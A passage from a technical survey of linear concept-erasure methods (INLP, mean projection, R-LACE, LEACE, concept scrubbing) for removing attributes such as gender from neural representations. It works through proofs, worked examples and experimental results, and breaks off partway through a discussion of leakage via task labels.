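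Ravfogel and colleagues reported in 2020 that INLP raised the correlation between the vectors' similarity scores and human judgments from 0.373 to 0.489, and suggested that gender had been distorting the scores. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of the rise came after gender was already close to linearly unreadable. When they applied one mean projection followed by 34 projections along random directions, the correlation averaged 0.478 over 500 runs. The improvement therefore came mainly from having fewer dimensions, which is good evidence that INLP's later rounds were doing something other than removing gender.

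One direction may not always be enough. A few extreme vectors can pull a group's average away from most of its members, and deleting the difference between averages may then leave the groups easy to separate. For the biographies, Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of the 28 professions. Their results were about as good as INLP's overall, though the decision gap for BERT shrank less. A nonlinear network still recovered gender from the GloVe vectors with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection.

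### R-LACE: a game with a limited opponent

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* returns to the idea of an adversarial game, but restricts both sides. One side chooses a projection P that deletes exactly k dimensions, and the other chooses the weights w of a linear predictor:

min over w, max over P: Σ ℓ(Z, wᵀPh)

Here ℓ is the predictor's loss, such as cross-entropy, and the sum runs over the training examples. INLP finds the best w and removes its direction from the data, whereas solving this game means finding the k dimensions whose removal leaves even the best w with a high loss.

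For least squares, the solution is the direction Xᵀz. Logistic regression has no such formula, and searching among projections is awkward because each direction must be either deleted or kept. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore relax the problem, which gives their method, R-LACE, its name. The projection can be written as P = I − Q, where Q projects onto the k deleted dimensions and so has k eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. R-LACE allows Q to be any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k, so it can partly delete a direction. The set of these matrices, called the Fantope, is the smallest convex set that contains all the rank-k orthogonal projections.

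Training alternates between two updates:

1. A gradient step on w lowers the predictor's loss.
2. A gradient step on Q raises the loss, after which the algorithm shifts and clips Q's eigenvalues so that they again lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k.

At the end, the algorithm rounds Q to a true projection, which is necessary because a linear predictor can undo a partial deletion by using larger weights. In a test with k = 6, six of Q's eigenvalues were close to 1 before rounding and the rest were close to 0.

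In the relaxed game, the logistic loss is a convex function of the projection P when the predictor w is fixed, and maximising a convex function is not generally easy. Ravfogel and colleagues instead describe the game as convex for the predictor and concave for the projection, which would make it comparatively easy to solve. They also note that alternating updates can cycle even in well-behaved games, and they saw the loss fluctuate in their experiments. To deal with this, R-LACE freezes the projection at regular intervals, trains a linear classifier to convergence and records the loss. It keeps the projection that gave the highest loss.

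R-LACE addresses several weaknesses of neural adversarial training. It uses fully trained classifiers to choose the final projection, so a projection cannot be chosen merely because the training predictor was undertrained. The underlying vectors never change, and the projection can only delete k dimensions. It therefore cannot flip a sign or hide the attribute in a new nonlinear code, as a neural encoder can, and it does limited damage to other information. However, R-LACE addresses only linear leakage.

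Ravfogel and colleagues compared the approaches on Bias in Bios, where chance accuracy for gender is 53.5%. They used BERT without further training, BERT further trained to predict professions, and BERT trained to predict professions with gradient reversal against a gender adversary.

| Representation | Fresh probe on gender | Profession accuracy | Decision gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 99.3% | 79.1% | 14.5 |
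| + INLP, 1 dimension | 99.0% | 79.1% | 13.7 |
| + INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 9.9 |
| + R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.5% | 78.9% | 10.9 |
| BERT trained on professions | 96.9% | 85.1% | 12.3 |
| + INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.0% | 85.0% | 11.3 |
| + R-LACE, 1 dimension | 54.6% | 85.1% | 11.7 |
| BERT with a linear adversary | 99.2% | 84.9% | 12.4 |
| BERT with a nonlinear adversary | 99.6% | 84.9% | 12.8 |

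In the last two rows, the gap between the adversaries' accuracy and that of fresh probes is far larger than in the 2018 experiment. The adversaries' accuracy fell below 55% during training, but fresh probes on the finished vectors were more than 99% accurate. Adversarial training left gender almost fully recoverable, while deleting a single dimension reduced linear probes to about chance.

The number of dimensions mattered most for the original BERT, where 100 rounds of INLP lowered profession accuracy by seven points and R-LACE lowered it by less than one. Deleting dimensions lowered accuracy much less when BERT had been trained on professions. In both cases the gap in decisions shrank much less than the probe's advantage did, so probe accuracy doesn't reliably predict how even the decisions will be.

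On GloVe, deleting one dimension with R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to nearly 50%, while INLP had not reached chance after deleting 20. INLP was faster in the experiments of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, where it took 14 rounds, and differences in the word vectors and classifiers could explain the gap. Both comparisons support the view that removing one well-chosen direction is enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting gender on this data. Nonlinear classifiers still predicted it with over 90% accuracy after R-LACE.

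### Why a probe picks up task features

INLP assumes that a probe trained to predict gender will find the directions that encode gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can be wrong even under ideal conditions. They suppose that h splits neatly into attribute features, z_p, and task features, z_m, and that a linear classifier can predict the attribute perfectly from z_p alone. A probe could then ignore z_m without losing accuracy. But if the task and the attribute are correlated, the probe may still use z_m because using it widens the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest vector.

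The proof starts with the best probe that uses only z_p and looks at its *margin points*, the vectors closest to its boundary. It assumes that some direction ε in the task features also separates the margin points by attribute. For a number α slightly below 1, it builds a new probe

α · (w_p·z_p) + ‖w_p‖ · √(1 − α²) · (ε·z_m)

whose weights have the same total length as before. Moving α away from 1 costs each margin point an amount proportional to 1 − α. The gain from the task features is proportional to √(1 − α²), which is much larger when α is close to 1. If α is 0.99, the first quantity is 0.01 and the second is 0.14. The other vectors have room to spare, so a small enough change doesn't bring them too close to the boundary. The new probe has a wider margin, and a classifier that maximises the margin must therefore give some weight to z_m.

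For example, suppose there is one feature of each kind, written as (z_p, z_m). One group has the vectors (1, 0.5), (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and the other has their negatives. The sign of z_p gives the group, and the sign of z_m gives the task label. A probe that uses only z_p has a margin of 1. The maximum-margin probe has a margin of 1.118 and weights in the ratio 2 to 1, so INLP deletes the direction (2, 1).

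That deletion damages the task feature. The vectors (3, 0.5) and (−3, 0.5) have the same task label but belong to different groups, and the deletion maps them to (0.4, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1.6). A task classifier that uses the sign of z_m gave both vectors the same label before the deletion but gives them different labels afterward, so its output now depends on the attribute the deletion was meant to remove.

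Kumar and colleagues call this "mixing". They prove that later projections cannot undo it and that each further round normally shortens the vectors, so enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

Their result for adversarial training uses the same argument with the roles exchanged. A task classifier can widen its margin by using attribute features, even if it doesn't need them. They prove that some encoder keeps attribute information and gives the task classifier a wider margin than the ideal encoder would, while the adversary's accuracy stays the same. With further assumptions about the margin points, the encoder that keeps the attribute scores better on the combined training objective. Unlike the lag described earlier, this failure doesn't depend on a slow or badly trained adversary.

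### How far the argument reaches

The theorems make strong assumptions: the network's vectors are fixed and centred on zero, the two kinds of feature occupy separate coordinates, both classifiers are linear, and training maximises the margin. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution only on separable data and after very long training. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, when the attribute has a single feature, the probe uses task features if and only if those features separate the margin points. The theory therefore shows a way projection can fail, but not how often real probes meet the conditions.

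To find out whether the failures occur in practice, Kumar and colleagues ran experiments without these restrictions. They used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, on three datasets:

- MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and the attribute is the presence of words such as "nobody"
- the PAN16 tweets, with mentions as the task and gender as the attribute
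- the race-labelled tweets, with sentiment as the task

The fourth dataset was artificial, so they could edit the attribute, sentence length, directly in the text. They varied κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the attribute agree. A κ of 0.5 means the two are uncorrelated.

The INLP experiments started with task classifiers trained on examples that all had the same attribute value, so the classifiers had no reason to use the attribute and removing it should have changed nothing. On MultiNLI, INLP eventually reduced the task classifier to random guessing at every κ above 0.5, and on both tweet datasets accuracy fell below 60%. On the artificial data, accuracy collapsed in the same way even at κ = 0.5, and it collapsed sooner when κ was higher.

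Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On the artificial data with κ = 0.8, task accuracy began to drop around the seventh round. At that point, changing the sentence length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began. These results also undermine *amnesic probing*, which removes an attribute with INLP and treats a drop in task accuracy as evidence that the model was using it, because here accuracy dropped even for models that were not using the attribute.

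Two features of these tests make INLP look worse than it might in use. First, Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier frozen in the main experiments, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the last layer, which could recover some of the early losses. Second, the task label and the attribute are correlated. If they agree 80% of the time, any vectors that let a linear classifier predict the task perfectly also let one predict the attribute with 80% accuracy. Reducing every linear classifier for the attribute to chance accuracy must therefore damage task performance, whichever directions INLP removes.

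For adversarial training, they needed a measure of whether a classifier uses the attribute, since a probe shows only that the attribute is available. Their *spuriousness score* looks at the examples where the usual correlation is reversed:

score = |1 − (the classifier's accuracy on these examples) / (a clean classifier's accuracy on them)|

If a clean classifier is right on 80% of these examples and the tested one on 60%, the score is 0.25. General damage to the classifier can also raise the score, but on the artificial data the score correlated strongly (0.83) with the effect of editing the attribute directly.

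Adversarial training lowered the score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and it did not significantly reduce the score on the other three datasets. When Kumar and colleagues started from a clean MultiNLI classifier, adversarial training made the classifier start using the attribute. They had chosen the adversary's weight to remove as much of the attribute as possible, so a poor choice of weight probably doesn't explain these results.

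They conjecture that any removal method built on a probe will fail in similar ways. Mean projection uses no probe, and it does better in the six-vector example. The group averages differ along (14, 1), which is much closer to the pure attribute direction than the SVM's (2, 1). Removing this direction changes the task features of (3, 0.5) and (−3, 0.5) to about 0.28 and 0.71. They are no longer equal because the correlation still tilts the direction slightly, but both are positive and the task classifier still assigns both vectors the same label.

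## LEACE: an exact guarantee against linear probes

Mean projection trains no classifier, yet it hid gender from linear classifiers in one step, where INLP needed 14. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues prove a theorem in *LEACE* that explains why. Linear guardedness holds exactly when every attribute group has the same average vector. The paper then derives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal, called least-squares concept erasure (LEACE).

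### Why equal averages defeat linear probes

A linear predictor outputs b + Wh, where b and W are constants that training chooses. If every value of the attribute occurs with some positive probability, the following conditions are equivalent:

- For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. This is linear guardedness.
- The average of h is the same in every attribute group.
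- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with every group indicator, a variable that is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else.

A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never greater than the average of the losses at those scores. Cross-entropy, squared error and the hinge loss used in SVMs are all convex in the predictor's score, but the error rate is not.

The conditions on averages and covariances are two ways of writing the same thing. For coordinate i and the indicator Z_j of group j,

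Cov(h_i, Z_j) = P(Z_j = 1) · (E[h_i | group j] − E[h_i])

and the probability is not zero, so the covariance vanishes exactly when the group's average equals the overall average.

To prove that equal averages are enough, take any linear predictor and any convex loss ℓ. Jensen's inequality states that the average value of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Applied within each group, it gives

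E[ℓ(b + Wh, Z)] ≥ E[ℓ(b + W·E[h | Z], Z)]

The right-hand side is the loss the predictor would have if every vector were replaced by its group's average. When all groups share the average E[h], it becomes E[ℓ(b + W·E[h], Z)]. Since b + W·E[h] is the same for every input, this is the loss of a constant predictor. Every linear predictor therefore has at least as high a loss as some constant predictor.

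The converse needs only cross-entropy. Suppose Z is 0 or 1, a share p of people have Z = 1, and no logistic regression beats the best constant prediction, which is p. Then a small move of the weights away from zero cannot lower the loss, so the gradient with respect to the weights must be zero there:

E[(p − Z)·h] = p·E[h] − p·E[h | Z = 1] = 0

Since p is not zero, the people with Z = 1 have the same average vector as everyone, so the people with Z = 0 must too.

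Mean projection makes the two averages equal by construction, so by the theorem, it has the same guarantee as LEACE. However, it changes the vectors more than necessary.

### Deriving the smallest edit

An affine edit has the form r(h) = Ph + b. If C is the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of h and the group indicators, this matrix becomes PC after the edit, so the edit guards the attribute exactly when PC = 0. This means P must delete every direction in the columns of C. For an attribute with two values, there is one such direction, the difference between the group averages.

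This leaves a lot of freedom. Replacing every vector with zero satisfies the condition and destroys everything else. Belrose and colleagues therefore look for the edit with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(h) − h‖². Write μ for the average of h and Σ for its covariance matrix. The solution has three steps:

1. Subtract μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2). This *whitens* the data, so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
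2. Delete the directions that covary with the attribute, which are now the columns of WC, by an ordinary orthogonal projection.
3. Undo the whitening and add μ back.

If Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WC, the whole edit is

r(h) = h − W⁻¹ Q W (h − μ)

When h doesn't vary at all in some directions, Σ has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place.

Whitening makes the minimisation easy. The whitened coordinates can be rotated so that the first few contain all the covariance with the attribute and the rest contain none. Each original coordinate of h is a weighted sum of these rotated coordinates, and an edited coordinate may use only those without covariance. These are uncorrelated with the deleted ones, so changing their weights cannot make up for the deletion, and the closest allowed sum keeps their original weights. This argument works for each coordinate of h separately,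 so LEACE is optimal even if errors in some coordinates count for more than errors in others. The same holds after any rotation of h, so the edit is smallest under every norm that comes from an inner product.

With two groups, the formula simplifies. Let c be the single column of C:

r(h) = h − c · [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c]

Up to scale, cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) is the least-squares prediction of the attribute from h. LEACE moves each vector along the difference between the averages, in proportion to this prediction. Mean projection moves vectors along the same line, but the distance depends on how far h already lies in that direction, including any part unrelated to the attribute.

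Mean projection and LEACE are the same when the data are already centred and white. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the related practice of controlling a generative model by projecting a difference of averages out of its internal vectors.

### A worked example

This example adapts one from the paper's appendix. Let the attribute s be +1 or −1 equally often, let u be an independent quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, and let h = (u + s, u). The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The first coordinate has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. In this case, whitening turns (h₁, h₂) into (2h₁ − h₂, 3h₂ − h₁)/√5, and the steps are:

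| Step | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | u + s | u |
| After whitening | (u + 2s)/√5 | (2u − s)/√5 |
| After deleting the direction (2, −1) | u/√5 | 2u/√5 |
| After undoing the whitening | u | u |

LEACE maps (h₁, h₂) to (h₂, h₂). For instance, (1.4, 0.4) becomes (0.4, 0.4). Only the first coordinate changes, always by 1, so the mean squared change is 1. Mean projection sets the first coordinate to 0, so its mean squared change is the variance of h₁, which is 2.

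An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a given line, whereas LEACE selects the line that hides s with the least mean squared change. Any map to (k·h₂, h₂) hides s, and its mean squared change is (1 − k)² + 1, which is smallest when k = 1. LEACE therefore moves points horizontally to the line h₁ = h₂. The projection is *oblique* because this movement is not perpendicular to the line. It uses the second coordinate to rebuild the part of the first that had nothing to do with s.

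That reconstruction doesn't help every later classifier. A linear classifier trained on (h₂, h₂) and one trained on (0, h₂) can both use only u. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves more generally that if two projections delete the same directions, linear classifiers trained afterwards without regularisation make identical predictions, provided that the loss has a unique minimum. A smaller edit matters when the later layers stay frozen, as they usually do in a language model, or when training penalises large weights. Even then, the smallest change need not be the most useful one. The paper's method instead chooses the projection to preserve the covariance between h and a task label.

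LEACE is also the smallest edit only among affine maps. Belrose's organisation, EleutherAI, later derived the smallest edit among all functions of h. If each vector's true label is available at the time of the edit, an even smaller edit shifts each group so that its average matches the overall average. EleutherAI warns that this version can make the attribute easier for nonlinear classifiers to recover. Suppose a coordinate contains only whole numbers, and the edit shifts one group by 0.7 and the other by −0.7. The fractional part of the coordinate then identifies the group.

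### What unequal spread leaves behind

LEACE hides s completely in the example so far, because u is independent of s. Now let u be normal with variance 0.2 when s = −1 and 1.8 when s = +1. The overall variance of u is still 1, and its average is still zero in both groups. LEACE uses only averages and covariances, none of which have changed, so it computes the same map and outputs (u, u).

The best logistic regression on these vectors gives every vector a 50% probability of s = +1. But the groups differ in spread, and their densities cross where |u| is about 0.70, so the most accurate possible classifier guesses s = +1 whenever |u| exceeds that value. It is right for 60% of one group and 88% of the other, or 74% overall.

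A hand-picked linear rule can still beat chance here. Guessing s = +1 whenever u exceeds 0.70 is right about 62% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, not accuracy. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for AUC. They note that a linear score can be informative even when the averages are equal, but a probe that minimises a strictly convex loss, such as the logistic loss, outputs a constant.

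Extreme values can make the difference much larger. Suppose two groups are equally large. One group's vectors are all at 0, while nine tenths of the other group's are at −1 and one tenth at 9. Both averages are 0, so the best logistic regression predicts 50% for everyone. A cut at −0.5 classifies 95% of people correctly. An attacker who searches directly for the most accurate cut could therefore predict group membership even when ordinary training fails.

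Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to every linear predictor having the same average output in each group, a fairness criterion they call statistical parity. The criterion applies to the predictor's scores, and decisions based on those scores can still differ between groups. In the normal example, a rule that accepts everyone with u above 0.70 accepts 30% of one group and 6% of the other.

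### Comparison with iterative nullspace projection

INLP finds its directions by training classifiers, whereas LEACE computes them from the covariances.

| | INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Each projection disables the classifier it came from; tests on the available sample must show that others fail too | No linear predictor beats a constant under any convex loss on the fitting data |
| Directions removed | One per round for two groups, often dozens in total | At most one for two groups, and at most k − 1 for k groups |
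| Distortion | No control over the size of the total edit | Smallest mean squared change of any affine edit with the guarantee |
| Computation | Trains a new classifier every round | One pass over the data for averages and covariances, then a matrix formula |
| Labels | Attribute labels for fitting, none for later use | Attribute labels for fitting, none for later use |

Belrose and colleagues compared how well LEACE and INLP remove 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from BERT's internal vectors. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

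The size of the edit also changed the conclusion of an amnesic probing experiment on how much BERT depends on part of speech. The experiment edited one layer at a time and tested how well BERT could still fill in missing words. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas with LEACE, performance barely changed before layer 8 and fell most at layer 11. Since INLP had deleted hundreds of dimensions, its peak at layer 6 may reflect the loss of other information rather than part of speech.

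They also tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, using vectors from the last layer of a frozen BERT. After the deletion of one direction, a logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close with a similarly small edit but took about a hundred times as long, while INLP needed a much larger edit. The effect on predicting professions was:

| | Original vectors | After LEACE | After LEACE, with refitted profession classifier |
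|---|---|---|---|
| Profession accuracy | 79.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Decision gap, points | 19.8 | 8.4 | 15.8 |

The middle column appears to come from the classifier fitted before the edit, since the paper reports a refitted one separately. With that classifier, the gap more than halved, and its correlation with the share of women in each profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting undid most of the improvement in the gap, although gender remained just as hidden from linear probes. The gap compares men and women within each profession, whereas LEACE equalises their averages over all biographies together. A company that edits its vectors and then trains a new classifier on them should expect the smaller improvement seen after refitting.

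### Scrubbing a concept from every layer

A deep network has many layers, and later ones may recompute what an edit removed. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer. The edits must be fitted in order, because each one changes the inputs to all later layers:

1. Run the data up to the first layer and fit LEACE to the vectors there.
2. Edit those vectors and pass them to the next layer.
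3. Fit a new LEACE edit to the vectors that arrive, and continue to the last layer.

They scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, using tags from a separate program. For each family, they fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens and evaluated the scrubbed models on another 4.2 million. One comparison deleted the same number of directions as LEACE, but chose them at random. Another used SAL, which deletes the same directions as LEACE from any given set of vectors, but by an orthogonal projection.

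The table gives the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The last column is for a baseline that ignores context and uses only how common each token is.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
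| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The random deletions did almost no harm, so the number of deleted dimensions cannot explain the losses. But the size of the effect is hard to interpret, because three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than the baseline that ignores context. A model that had lost only its knowledge of part of speech could still match that baseline, so the edits must also have disrupted something else, perhaps by giving frozen layers inputs unlike those in training.

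The difference between LEACE and SAL supports the same conclusion. Both delete the same directions at the first layer, yet SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE raised it by 1.04. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. LEACE may also overestimate it, though by less. Random directions are also a weak control, because most of them contain little that a model depends on.

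Scrubbing was also sometimes unstable. An oblique projection can lengthen vectors, and in early experiments the vectors grew uncontrollably long at certain layers of some models. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending the LEACE matrix with SAL's whenever LEACE would have increased the total variance. Both matrices delete the required directions, so any blend of them does too.

### The guarantee covers the fitting data

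LEACE equalises the groups' averages only on the sample used to fit it. On new data from the same source, the averages will still differ slightly, or perhaps substantially if the vectors have many dimensions and the sample is small.

Suppose h has 768 coordinates, as in the standard version of BERT. Within each group, the coordinates are independent and normal with variance 1, and the true group averages are one unit apart. Before erasure, the best linear classifier is right 69% of the time. If LEACE estimates the averages from 1,000 examples per group, the random errors across 768 coordinates add up to more than the true difference, so LEACE deletes a direction well away from the correct one. After that deletion, the best linear classifier is still right about 65% of the time on new vectors. With 100,000 examples per group, its accuracy falls to about 52%.

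A test of LEACE on the data it was fitted to cannot detect this problem, because the theorem guarantees the result on that data. According to *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026), earlier work, including *LEACE*, often fitted the edit and trained the probe on the same data. The paper's own tests use three separate sets of data to fit the edit, train the probe and score the probe. In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026), after LEACE had edited the features of ResNet-18, an image network, the attribute could still be predicted with 58.5–59.8% accuracy on held-out data, compared with about 51% on the original data.

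Rounding can break the guarantee even on the data used to fit the edit. In the same experiments, a probe solved exactly by least squares reached 83–96% accuracy when both the edit and the probe used single-precision arithmetic. At every other precision tested, including double, its accuracy was about 51%. A probe trained by gradient descent did not reveal the problem, so a faulty edit can pass a test that uses a weak probe.

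The representation must also stay fixed. If the encoder keeps training after the edit, it can move the attribute into directions that LEACE doesn't delete. The system in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) therefore refits LEACE every five passes through the training data.

### Is linear erasure enough for a deep network?

Belrose and colleagues wanted to erase concepts from deep networks, whose later layers are nonlinear. They argue that linear erasure may be enough because interpretability research has often found that networks encode features in linear subspaces. They also doubt that anything stronger is practical, since an attribute could be present in h in encrypted form. They conjecture that hiding an attribute from every nonlinear classifier damages the representation, unless whoever does it knows in detail how the data was generated.

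The argument has a gap, because a network may encode an attribute linearly and also leave nonlinear traces of it. LEACE does not remove those traces, and later layers may convert them into linear ones. In the example with normal distributions, a single layer is enough. Suppose the next layer computes max(0, u) and max(0, −u), as the common ReLU units do. Each output averages 0.54 in the group with the larger spread and 0.18 in the other, so the averages are no longer equal. The two outputs add up to |u|, so a linear probe can now be right 74% of the time.

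Trained networks can contain such traces too. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used bird images in which the background always matched the type of bird. They found that LEACE can leave information about the background in the covariances, where a quadratic classifier can recover it.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that a linear probe could again read an object's spatial extent one attention step after the edit. The probe explained 90.9% of the variance, compared with 91.2% without the edit. Spatial extent is continuous, and for continuous attributes LEACE's guarantee covers only least-squares regression. Nonlinear traces could explain the recovery, but the edit was also fitted to the average of the model's vectors for each input, so the individual vectors may still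 have contained spatial extent in linear form.

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, tested the idea from the other direction, by training new networks on edited data. They applied LEACE to the pixels of small photographs so that all ten classes of object had the same average image, then trained networks to recognise the classes. The photographs still looked much the same to a person. They measured the difficulty of learning by description length, so higher values mean harder learning:

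| Network | Original images | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 |

Quirke and Belrose conclude that LEACE reliably makes a feature harder to learn. But it did not make the classes unlearnable for any of these networks, and for ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network, the increase in difficulty was no larger than the variation between runs. This is a hard test, because photographs contain far more nonlinear information about their subject than a sentence vector is likely to contain about its author's gender, but it is still the relevant test for an attacker who can train a large network on the edited vectors.

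Linear erasure has worked better when no further layers follow. Search engines often compare documents by the inner product of their vectors. The average inner product between randomly drawn documents from two groups depends only on the groups' average vectors. Once LEACE has equalised those averages across languages, documents in the same language are no more similar on average than documents in different languages. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), using LEACE to remove information about a document's language or source from its vector improved similarity comparisons, most of all when that attribute had dominated the original vectors. It never reduced performance at finding pairs of translations.

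## Recovering the attribute through task labels and multiclass classifiers

After LEACE, no linear predictor can use the vectors to predict the attribute better than a constant guess, at least on the fitting data. But a linear task classifier trained on those vectors usually outputs the label with the highest score, and choosing the highest score is not a linear operation. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show that the resulting labels can reveal an attribute even when no linear probe can recover it from the vectors.

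### Two task labels

The log-linear models studied include logistic regression and the softmax classifier, which extends it to several labels. One such model predicts a task label from the erased vector, and an attacker trains another to predict the attribute from that label alone. Choosing a label, like other computations on the vector, can raise the V-information about the attribute.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that when the task and the attribute each have two values, an attacker cannot recover the attribute from a linear classifier's task labels if no linear rule can recover it from the vector. An attacker who sees one of two labels can either guess the same group every time or guess a different group for each label. Both strategies are equivalent to applying a linear rule to the vector itself.

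The proof assumes that every classifier outputs one of just two probabilities, such as 90% and 10%. A classifier's log loss then depends only on how often it is right, so the theorem requires that no linear rule predict the attribute with useful *accuracy*, which LEACE does not guarantee. In the earlier example, the cut at −0.5 identified the group 95% of the time, so a task classifier that happened to use that cut would reveal the group through its two labels.

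A companion result uses accuracy directly. If the groups are equally common and no linear classifier identifies the group with accuracy above 50% + ε, then the share of people who receive a given task label differs between the groups by at most 2ε, however unevenly the true labels are distributed.

### Four task labels

With more labels the protection can fail completely. This version of the earlier two-bit example puts one vector in each quadrant of the plane, all equally common, and adds a task classifier whose weight vectors point into the four quadrants:

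| Vector | Group | Scores for labels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | B | 0, 2, 0, −2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | A | −2, 0, 2, 0 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | B | 0, −2, 0, 2 | 4 |

As before, the groups have the same average vector, so logistic regression cannot separate them. The four scores also average zero in each group. But the chosen label is always 1 or 3 for group A and 2 or 4 for group B, so it reveals the group.

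Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this to any data that linear boundaries can divide into regions containing only one group each. They prove that for such data, some multiclass classifier reveals almost the full bit of information about the attribute. Real groups rarely separate so cleanly, and the theorem does not show that training on an ordinary task would produce such a classifier.

Their experiments used R-LACE to hide gender in BERT vectors of the biographies in Bias in Bios. For 15 random pairs of professions, the predicted profession revealed much less about gender than the original vectors did. When they trained pairs of labels specifically to reveal gender, the labels still leaked some information about it on held-out biographies despite R-LACE.

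They then varied the number of labels from 2 to 64, again training the labels to reveal gender. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. A classifier that picks one of eight labels, followed by another that predicts gender from that label, is in effect a small nonlinear network, so this result agrees with the earlier experiments in which networks with one hidden layer recovered gender from linearly erased vectors. The result doesn't show that a classifier trained to predict professions would reveal as much about gender.

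### What the task label reveals by itself

A profession classifier can also reveal gender just by being accurate. If most nurses are women, a correct prediction of "nurse" is evidence about gender, whatever else the vector contains. He and colleagues therefore separate two sources of information:

- *Imputation* is what the true task label y reveals about Z because the two are associated.
- *Within-label leakage* is what the representation h reveals about Z among people who have the same task label. He and colleagues call it conditional leakage.

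Their main example is a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays, so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital doesn't want to disclose whether a patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Write β for this difference, which is 0.77. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can predict the tube with an AUC of

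½ + |β|/2 ≈ 0.886

If h adds no information about the attribute beyond what y provides, no attack using h can score above the ceiling of 0.886, even if the attacker also knows y. A higher score therefore proves that h leaks the attribute within labels. But a lower score doesn't rule out this leakage, because an attacker may distinguish patients with the same diagnosis while making poor use of the association between the attribute and the diagnosis.

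### Why overall and within-label guardedness conflict

Suppose h is linearly guarded within each task label. Any linear score computed from h then has the same average in both groups among people with the same label. Let this average be a when y = 0 and a + d when y = 1. If π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the groups Z = 1 and Z = 0 that have y = 1, the overall group averages are a + π₁d and a + π₀d. They differ by

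(π₁ − π₀)·d = β·d

Overall linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. When the task and the attribute are associated, β is not zero, so d must be zero, and the score has the same average for both task labels. In that case, a representation that keeps any linear task signal can be guarded overall or within each label, but not both.

He and colleagues illustrate the conflict with points in a plane, where one direction separates the task labels and another separates the groups within each label. The example below uses invented numbers for the same setup. The task label and group are each +1 or −1, and they agree for 80% of people, so β = 0.6.

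| Task label | Group | Share of people | Original vector | After LEACE | After removing only within-label differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| +1 | −1 | 10% | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| −1 | +1 | 10% | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |
| −1 | −1 | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |

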